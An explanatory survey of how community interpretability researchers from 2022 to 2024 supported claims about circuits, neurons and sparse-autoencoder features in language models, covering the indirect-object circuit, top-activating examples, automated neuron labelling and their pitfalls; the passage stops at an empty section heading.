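# Standards of evidence for circuit and feature claims in community interpretability research, 2022 to 2024

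## What circuit and feature claims say, and who made them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers do this by reading and altering the numbers inside the network. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 for work on image classifiers at OpenAI. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. They compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

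Between 2022 and 2024, small nonprofits, training programmes, students and independent researchers took up interpretability work. They published claims, for example, that one neuron tracks a particular word, or that about two dozen components together handle a point of grammar. Such claims can sound alike even when one asserts much more than another, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

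### How a transformer arrives at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. Words can be split in odd places. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is a single token with its leading space, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph".

At each position in a text, the model outputs a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives each token's probability of coming next, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. For example, the right name to follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released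 in 2019, on sentences of this kind. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

The other common measure is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 nats if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 10.8 if it spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. A model can do well on logit difference and less well on log loss. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability is only 49%, because "the", "her" and many other words could also follow. The probability given to those other words increases the loss without affecting the logit difference.

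The model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The list begins as an embedding, which the model has learned for that token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, mixes their streams according to those weights, transforms the mix and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that one set of matrices determines the weights and another determines what information the head moves, so researchers can study the two separately. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer,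 one more matrix converts the stream into logits.

Since every component contributes by addition, the end result is a sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. They can also credit each node with its own share of a logit. Because a normalisation step rescales the stream, these shares add up exactly only if the scale stays fixed. More importantly, although the components' outputs add, the components do not act independently. Changing an early head changes the stream that everything after it reads, so subtracting a head's share on paper can give a different answer from removing the head from the running model.

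### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers its components compute for a given input). The simplest candidate for such a direction is a single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

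Papers differ in what they require of a "feature". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any subspace of the model's representations, whether or not the subspace means anything. Calling something a feature therefore reports a result under the first definition, but only identifies a subspace to investigate under the second.

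A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation said to carry out a particular behaviour. In Olah's early work on images, the nodes were features. Wang and colleagues, and most who followed them in 2022 and 2023, instead used whole components such as attention heads. Researchers can run a circuit of this kind more or less on its own. They ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with uninformative values, and look at what the model still does.

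### Four strengths of claim

For example, when GPT-2 small reaches the end of the sentence about Mary and John, three attention heads in its later layers attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. These heads, which Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads, are part of a larger circuit for the task.

The most modest claim about such a head is that it matters to the behaviour. Researchers can support this claim by replacing the head's output, letting the rest of the model run, and comparing the result with a normal run. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the resulting difference as the component's indirect effect. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output along the direct route to the logits with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads, including the Name Movers, changed the logit difference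 much. Such an effect does not show what the head is doing. The absence of an effect is even harder to interpret, because a head can normally contribute to the behaviour even if disabling it changes the result little. When Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Movers, other heads that normally play no part in the task began copying the name instead.

A claim about a head's role, such as that it copies names, goes further. It needs evidence about what the head reads, what it writes, and whether the pattern holds beyond the sentences where someone first noticed it, and Wang and colleagues checked all three.

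- On the test sentences, the heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59.
- Over 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in favour of that name (a correlation above 0.81).
- They then simulated a head attending entirely to one name, across 1,000 samples, and asked whether that name came out among the five highest logits. It did more than 95% of the time for each Name Mover, against less than 20% for an average head.

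Much of the evidence's strength comes from the last comparison, since 95% would mean little if most heads scored 90%. The writing test also matters, because two other heads attend to names in the same way but lower the name's logit. Anyone who assigned roles from attention patterns alone would have concluded that those two heads raise it.

Even the word "copies" is ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying in a one-layer model using the eigenvalues of each head's token-to-token matrix, where a positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens raises its own logits. Ten of the 12 heads appeared to be copying by this test, but Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposedly copying. A head that copies names whenever it attends to them may also do something quite different on text without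 names.

Next comes sufficiency: these components together produce the behaviour without help from the rest. The Name Movers fail this on their own, because they depend on earlier heads to steer their attention away from John. Testing a larger set means ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues recommend running the same test on random sets of the same size. By their account a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Nor does sufficiency make a circuit unique. Joshi and colleagues point out that a different set of components might do equally well, in which case the evidence supports "a circuit for this task" and not "the circuit". (They also use "sufficient" more loosely than Barez and colleagues do, for any intervention that is enough to shift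 the output. The literature contains both senses.)

The strongest claim is to have found the whole algorithm. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm would be to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides such an explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it is located. To support the claim, researchers need to find each intermediate quantity in the activations and show that changing it alters the output as the algorithm predicts. Changes that are irrelevant under the algorithm should not affect the output, which is the idea behind causal scrubbing. The explanation should also hold on inputs that nobody used to develop it. Finally, no rival algorithm should pass the same tests, which is the hardest condition to meet because nobody can list all the rivals.

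Few community studies explicitly claimed this much. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) criticises Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit covers every causal pathway. The criticism seems a little harsh, because Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the most demanding versions of the test.

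Even a complete account of a model may be of limited use. Elhage and colleagues could write out their one-layer models in full, as tables showing how each token affects every other, but a single table had around 2.5 billion entries. They compared the result to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but nobody can hold all of it in their head.

Claims are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their methods allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use out of habit without intending a causal meaning. Joshi and colleagues blame loose terminology more than bad findings. Readers still have to check the experiment to learn whether a head matters,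 copies, or is sufficient.

### Who did the work, and who checked it

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how this community formed. Many of its members came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding how it works would help reduce that risk. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication, arguing that it would speed up progress in AI capabilities.

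Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was one centre of this research. All five researchers who did the Name Mover work were there, one of them also at UC Berkeley. In October 2022 it invited applications for REMIX, a research programme that ran for about a month that winter. Participants needed no background in interpretability and were to pursue investigations that Redwood described as similar to its own recent ones. Redwood's staff thought the lack of a clear standard for judging explanations had made it hard to spread such research over many people. They offered causal scrubbing as a remedy, while noting that it could reject an explanation but not confirm one. They also admitted that they had picked behaviours they expected to be easy to explain.

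MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers to AI safety, became another main route into interpretability research. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that grew out of an online collective, supplied shared materials, including sparse autoencoders (small networks that split activations into candidate features) for every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B model.

The hackathon was the quickest route. Apart Research held *The Interpretability Hackathon* over a weekend in November 2022. *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, by Esben Kran and Neel Nanda, who judged it, reports that 147 people signed up and about 70 of them submitted 25 projects. Participants rated one another's entries before the judges chose the winners. Within weeks of the original paper, one team re-tested the finding that other heads take over from disabled Name Movers, and found that they did so with each of the several ablation methods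 it tried.

Another winning project shortened the texts that activate a neuron by deleting words one at a time. Nanda, a judge, praised it but immediately and publicly pointed out a basic flaw: in a GPT-2-style model, a neuron's activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so altering later words is meaningless. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page, which collects posts from this series of hackathons, lists the results post with 81 points and no comments. A later post from the series, on a GPT-2 neuron associated with the word "an", drew 23 comments.

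Comments were the usual form of review, and authors often asked for them. *The Residual Expansion*, an informal note on how to think about transformer circuits, invites readers to say whether the idea is "obviously flawed in some way". LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which members reassess and vote on posts from an earlier year. The delay gives members time to find problems with a claim, but few write reviews. GreaterWrong's *Redwood Research* listing shows one review for a 2023 post with 22 comments and four for another with 26. Whether anyone reran an experiment depended on individual interest.

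Community and company research were never sharply separate. Nanda worked on the transformer framework at Anthropic, then independently, and was about to join DeepMind when the podcast AXRP interviewed him for an episode released in early 2023. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the Name Mover paper at Redwood and is listed under Google DeepMind in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), alongside people from Anthropic, EleutherAI, MATS and several universities. A community study is one led from outside the large AI companies, though its authors may well include company staff.

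Academic researchers who had been studying language models since about 2016 criticized some of this work for rediscovering methods and overlooking earlier literature. The criticism matters for standards of evidence because their own field had already had an embarrassing problem with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Researchers had therefore published the case for testing a method on something random well before 2022.

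Peer review came gradually, as researchers began submitting work to general machine-learning conferences. They mostly passed over specialised language-research venues, where reviewers were most likely to remember the problems with probes. Reviewers at any venue would have had few agreed procedures to apply. As late as 2024, Mueller and colleagues found that most interpretability studies, including academic ones, relied on ad hoc evaluations.

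## Examples that activate a neuron most strongly

The easiest evidence to gather about a neuron is a list of the texts that activate it most, which requires no prior theory about what the neuron does. A researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, records the neuron's activation at every token, and sorts the texts by the highest activation in each. They then read the top 20 or so with the strongly activating tokens highlighted. If the texts have something in common, such as a topic or a word, that becomes the neuron's label.

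In 2022 Neel Nanda launched Neuroscope, a website with a page for every neuron in a range of language models, listing the text that activates the neuron most strongly. Anyone could use it to label a neuron in a few minutes. One of Nanda's examples, neuron 456 in a small one-layer model, activates on " the" after " love", apparently in the comments on arts and crafts blogs. Nanda advised readers who found a pattern like this to feed the model varied text and refine their idea of what the neuron does, which took more work than labelling it from the website.

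### How 20 matching texts can mislead

A hypothetical neuron activates on 10,000 of the 10 million tokens in a collection. Passages about chess contain 2,000 of those tokens, with an average activation of 8, and recipes contain the other 8,000, with an average of 2. The 20 strongest examples are all about chess, so a researcher calls it a chess neuron, although 80% of the tokens that activate it are in recipes. The neuron also stays inactive on 500 of the collection's 2,500 chess tokens.

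One way to grade a neuron's label is to treat it as a prediction of when the neuron will activate. Precision is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of the neuron's activations that occur on tokens fitting the label.

precision = 2,000 / 2,500 = 80%

recall = 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.32 here. Some researchers treat the neuron as predicting the topic instead, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same.

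Judging by the top 20 examples alone, recall appears to be 100%. The list gives no information about precision, because it excludes chess passages that leave the neuron inactive. A random sample of 20 of the neuron's activations would have shown that recall is much lower, since only about four of them would be about chess.

Weak activations are worth examining because together they can add as much to the residual stream as strong ones, although each adds less. In this example, recipes produce 8,000 activations of strength 2, and chess passages produce 2,000 of strength 8. Both total 16,000, so half of what the neuron adds to the stream comes from recipes.

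A neuron's strongest examples can show only part of what activates it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes such a neuron in the smallest model in EleutherAI's Pythia family. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". In a separate 300 million tokens, it activated on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven".

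### One neuron, three meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher uses, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. The team, also at Google, treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through the model. In each of three collections, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 would have made a convincing case for a different label. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

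Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets (80%) and 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), so the annotators were mostly not imagining the patterns. But the patterns rarely carried over from one collection of sentences to another. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

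The team also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. Both annotators found patterns for 27 of 33 directions (82%), just as often as for neurons. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region of the embedding space. The sentences farthest in any direction within one collection therefore tend to be close together and similar, even if the direction means nothing. Pooling the collections would not have solved the problem. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, the ranges of their top ten activations did not overlap, so one collection would have filled the whole pooled list and hidden the other's pattern.

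The random-direction result may not carry over fully to the MLP neurons that community researchers mostly studied. BERT's 768 numbers come from its residual stream, where Gurnee and colleagues see no particular reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates. An MLP neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which is some reason to expect features to line up with it. In Pythia, MLP neurons were better than random mixtures at picking out two-word phrases. But the top 20 examples for the "Schönhe" neuron, which is also an MLP neuron, were no less misleading.

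### Choosing neurons after looking at them

Researchers who can browse thousands of neurons tend to write about the clearest ones. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper criticized this habit in a series of posts. He compared the striking images in a well-known paper on image neurons with those for randomly chosen neurons, which were much harder to interpret. A network also has so many neurons and connections that some will seem to form a sensible circuit. Researchers who present those few as findings, without correcting for how many they looked through, have tested many hypotheses and reported only the ones that seemed to succeed.

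The arithmetic supports Casper here. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family, has 307,200 MLP neurons. If all of them were meaningless, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of activating most strongly on 20 texts that look alike, searching the whole model would still turn up about 307 such neurons.

Casper extended the complaint to the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues' rule for the sentence about Mary and John was to output the only name that does not repeat. Casper checked this rule against a story in which Alice reminds Bob of Charlie's birthday, mentioning Charlie twice, and Bob then gives someone a present. The rule would output Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly output Charlie. Wang and colleagues had explained the model's behaviour on a narrow set of sentence templates, but not its broader ability to identify indirect objects.

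Selecting striking examples is an efficient way to come up with hypotheses to test. Casper largely accepted this defence, calling the proposed meanings of one image neuron a great hypothesis and objecting only to treating it as established. Selection is a problem when the examples that suggested a label are also the only evidence for it. It does little harm if a later test uses data that played no part in the selection. In the example above, requiring each of the 307 false finds to pass another one-in-a-thousand test on fresh text would leave 0.3 of them on average.

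Another remedy is to fix the rule for choosing neurons before reading any texts. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* reports a search for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. The researchers compared activations for every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found counterparts for only 1–5% of neurons. They expected these neurons to be the easiest to interpret, and readers at least know how the neurons were chosen.

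### The " an" neuron

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo went well beyond reading top examples in *We Discovered An Neuron*, their winning entry for a 2023 hackathon. They investigated how GPT-2 Large predicts "an" instead of "a" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet produced.

"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" gave the model a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model assigned " an" a probability of 64%. When "apple" was changed to "lemon", it predicted " a" instead. The paper then used activation patching, copying one neuron's activation at a time from the apple run into the lemon run. Patching neuron 892 in layer 31 alone restored 50% of the difference between the " an" and " a" logits. Patching the layer's entire MLP restored 49%, so the other neurons in the layer added nothing useful.

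"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" used Neuroscope only after other evidence had pointed to the neuron. The neuron's top 20 examples there were all tokens just before " an". To test whether this held for weaker activations, the study ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The share of cases in which " an" was the model's top prediction rose with the neuron's activation and reached 100% at the highest activations. The neuron's output weights also support the link to " an". The vector it adds to the residual stream matches " an" better than it matches any other token, and no other neuron matches " an" as well.

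Miller and Neo also published a less successful case. They used the weights to find a neuron for " though", but its activation predicted the token much less cleanly, and the neuron also promoted " however". After they tightened their search to exclude such neurons, the five best matches all gave clean graphs. Publishing the failure showed readers how often a neuron doesn't correspond to a single token, which a single success would have hidden.

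The study has gaps. The patching result rests on a single pair of prompts. The graph shows how often a given activation goes with " an", but not how many of the model's roughly 1,500 " an" predictions involved the neuron at all. Miller and Neo thought other neurons might be responsible for some of them, and said they still had no full answer to their original question. Even so, the top-activating texts, the wider sample, the intervention and the weights could each have contradicted the label, and none did, which is impressive for a hackathon project.

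### Sparse probing and the French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues reversed the usual order by starting with a property, such as "this text is in French", and searching for the neuron that best predicted it. The project, which grew out of the MATS programme, covered over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that uses only a few neurons, or just one. Researchers train it on labelled examples and measure its F1 on examples left out of the training. Unlike reading the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, this method requires researchers to choose the property they are testing for in advance. The data also include texts without the property, so a neuron that activates everywhere scores badly.

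To study languages, the researchers used proceedings of the European Parliament and found neurons that activated almost exclusively on French. Averages over a whole passage could not distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded the activation on every token. They then set the neuron's activation to zero and measured the loss. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other languages barely changed. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%.

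Several other labels changed on closer inspection. Neurons that had seemed to identify athletes in particular sports responded to anything about the sport, except the hockey neuron, which appeared to respond to text about Canada. The best candidate for a passive-verb neuron activated on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95 on the probing data, yet titles explained less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of the rest were on section headings. The probing data had compared titles with random other tokens, and headings are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

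Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron that responds to French text also activated on French names in English text. They recommended looking at the strongest activations in text where nobody expects French, because these can reveal rarer triggers that a random sample could easily miss. They thought the neuron did respond to a single feature, but stressed that this was extremely difficult to prove.

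### Do French neurons exist?

Nanda cited the French neuron as a sign of real structure inside models in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris was not convinced, and said the neuron might be doing "something inexplicable", but only when the text is French. Greenblatt added that a model may have many neurons that look like French neurons, and they cannot all be doing the same job. Each is probably doing something more specific, and the label may leave out much of what makes it useful to the model.

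Greenblatt described a way to measure this, which is to use the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token, subtract the prediction from the true value, and test how much the remainder affects the model. The label "French" predicts the same activation for every token in a French passage, so it cannot account for any variation within the passage. Setting the neuron to zero cannot confirm the label either, because zeroing any neuron that is useful only in French, whatever it does there, would raise the loss on French text and not on other languages.

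Nanda agreed with almost all of this. The team had studied the neuron only on the parliamentary text and had not tried hard to show that it activates on French alone. The model also had several French neurons, some of which mattered far more than others. Nanda still claimed that the model had more structure than a random one would, and Greenblatt accepted this. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much an explanation must account for to be worth having.

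It seems that the neuron detects French well in the text studied, and that nobody had shown what it computes. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) later used mostly the model's weights to identify context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. This makes such neurons less likely to be an artefact of how researchers select texts, but it does not answer Shlegeris's question about their function.

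### Letting a language model write the labels

Reading 20 texts for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would take one person years. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read the texts and label the neurons. They worked at OpenAI, so this was not a community study, but outside researchers soon adopted the method and tested the labels.

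GPT-4 first receives texts that strongly activate the neuron, with each token's activation marked, and writes a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts each token's activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

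*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the protocol to features from sparse autoencoders, with typical settings. The researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and kept the 20 with the highest average activation. GPT-4 saw five of those, and the scoring used another five strongly activating fragments and five random ones. Including the top fragments guarantees some activity to predict, since most neurons are inactive most of the time and a purely random sample might contain none.

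Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter score that Bills and colleagues proposed but mostly did not use because of its cost. It feeds the guessed activations back into the model and checks how far its predictions shift:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with guessed activations) / (shift with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the guesses work as well in the model as the real activations, and 0 means they work no better than a constant.

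Even by the easier measure, the average score for neurons in layer 10 was only 0.147. OpenAI said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI also warned that the explanations describe a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

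### Testing the best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed how a bad explanation can score above 0.8. For example, a neuron that activates only on "2000" might be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but this lowers the score only if at least one of the five random texts mentions 2001. If one text in 1,000 mentions it, the chance that any of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

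A label that is too narrow can also go undetected. In the chess example, recipe tokens that activate the neuron make up 0.08% of all tokens. Five random fragments contain 320 tokens, so there is about a 77% chance that they include none of these activations if the activations are evenly scattered, and a higher chance if they cluster in a few recipes. The label "chess" could therefore easily score close to 1.

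Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, later tested 18 scoring methods with two simple checks. One check made a correct label too narrow by deleting half of its positive cases at random, the other made it too broad by adding false ones, and a method passed if its score fell. Only five methods passed both, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when it was computed on a mix of top and random texts, so the sampling caused the failure. Asking people whether the strongest examples fit a label also failed because it measures only recall, so a neuron that activates only on pets would get a perfect score for the label "animals".

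Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by looking for errors directly. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the explanation, then tested whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the explanation. A manual check found over 95% of the sentences valid.

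Even among the 0.6% of GPT-4's explanations that the model itself scored highest, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. On average, a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the words its label covered, and half of the words that activated it fell outside the label. One neuron, labeled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, activated on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking, and also activated in a sentence about a software engineer. The average F1 was 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the labels did contain information about their neurons.

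Some of the errors depend on how one reads the label. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether this covers question marks. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous test sentences where they noticed them, but came to doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for explaining neurons.

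They also tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the activations they have for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, swapping the activations of the neurons that GPT-4's labels most strongly tied to each concept. On most tasks this worked about as well as swapping the activations of randomly chosen neurons, though number neurons did somewhat better.

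OpenAI wrote in its summary that the labels cover what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. But anyone who wants to use the labels to edit a model or check its safety also needs to know the neuron's causal effect. The test was sensitive enough to detect such effects. Swapping every MLP neuron changed the answers on all tasks, and neurons chosen only because their activations tracked the right words did far better than those chosen by label. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% still amounts to hundreds of neurons for each concept, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

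## Features found by sparse autoencoders

If a model stores features as directions spread over many neurons, labelling neurons one at a time often produces bad labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for those directions instead. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply the method to language models. They worked at EleutherAI, MATS and two small British organisations.

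### What the training rewards

An SAE takes the activations at one point in a model, a list of numbers x, and rewrites them as a sum of learned directions f₁, f₂ and so on. Each direction has a coefficient, which is the feature's activation. In Cunningham and colleagues' version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The rows of the matrix M are the directions, b contains a learned offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In practice b is negative, so a feature stays at zero unless x points far enough in its direction. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. The residual stream of Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, and a typical dictionary in this study had twice as many directions.

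Training adjusts M and b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. The researcher chooses α to set the balance between the two. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the coefficients smaller.

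Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity penalty measures whether a feature means anything or whether the model uses it. A direction may help to reconstruct x because texts on one subject have similar activations, even if no later layer uses that direction. The penalty assumes that only a few features are active at once. SAEs can recover the true features of synthetic data built that way, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no setting that stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

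In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. They also saw an advantage in the narrow training objective, which does not depend on what happens later in the model. If a feature has a sensible effect on the output, the training cannot have built that in.

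### Evidence from the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's automated explanation scoring to test 150 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features per layer. They did the same for single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions that are statistically independent. In early layers, SAE features scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, ICA directions scored about as well, and in the final layer SAE features had almost no lead.

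These baselines improved on reading top examples, because people often find patterns in random directions. A PCA direction is active on far more text than an SAE feature, which may make it harder to describe. Cunningham and colleagues limited PCA and ICA to as many active directions at a time as the SAE used, and found that this difference explained only a small part of the SAE's lead.

The scores were still modest. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which is in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. Scores fell considerably on purely random text, although SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers.

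A second experiment used the indirect object identification (IOI) task on Pythia-410M. The team took a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, and ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob. They then copied some of the feature activations from the Vanessa run into the Bob run:

x′ = x + sum over the chosen features of (new c − old c) × f

An algorithm chose which features to copy, according to how much each moved the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa sentence. SAE features achieved a given shift with fewer and smaller changes than PCA components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity. This is good evidence that SAE features allow more precise edits to the behaviour than PCA components do. It does not support any feature's label, because the algorithm selected features only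 by their effects.

The case studies did examine what individual features mean. Cunningham and colleagues found an apostrophe feature by checking which features were most active on one apostrophe. It ranked third, behind a feature for an unusually large coordinate and one for names like O'Brien. It activated mostly on apostrophes, and more weakly on some similar tokens such as other punctuation. Removing it mainly lowered the logit for the "s" that follows in words like "let's". They also traced a feature that predicts closing parentheses back through earlier layers, by ablating earlier features and seeing which ablations reduced its activation. The case studies checked both what activates a feature and what the feature does, but only for a few features that the researchers went looking for.

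The dictionaries also left out a lot of the information in the activations. Replacing Pythia-70M's layer 2 activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase of about 0.47 nats in log loss.

### What Anthropic checked

Bricken and colleagues published within weeks of the community study by Cunningham and colleagues. They trained on 8 billion activations, while the community study used at most 50 million and a training run took under an hour on one graphics card. But the model Bricken and colleagues studied had only one layer, with 512 neurons, which made each feature's effect on the output much easier to calculate.

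One of the best-known examples in "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. No single neuron in the model had a similar pattern of activation. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the model produce Arabic script. A sparse autoencoder trained on a second model, which differed only in its random seed, contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

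Bricken and colleagues said they picked such features because they were easy to analyse. To judge typical features, one author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable".

They also shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of that SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues ran no such control and did not have people score features blind, but they tested models with several layers and compared SAEs with PCA and ICA, which are harder to beat than neurons.

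Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the loss reduction the layer provides. Bricken and colleagues warned against concluding that 79% of the layer was understood, since some features had no clear meaning and explaining the remaining loss might take a very large number of features.

### Features as parts of circuits

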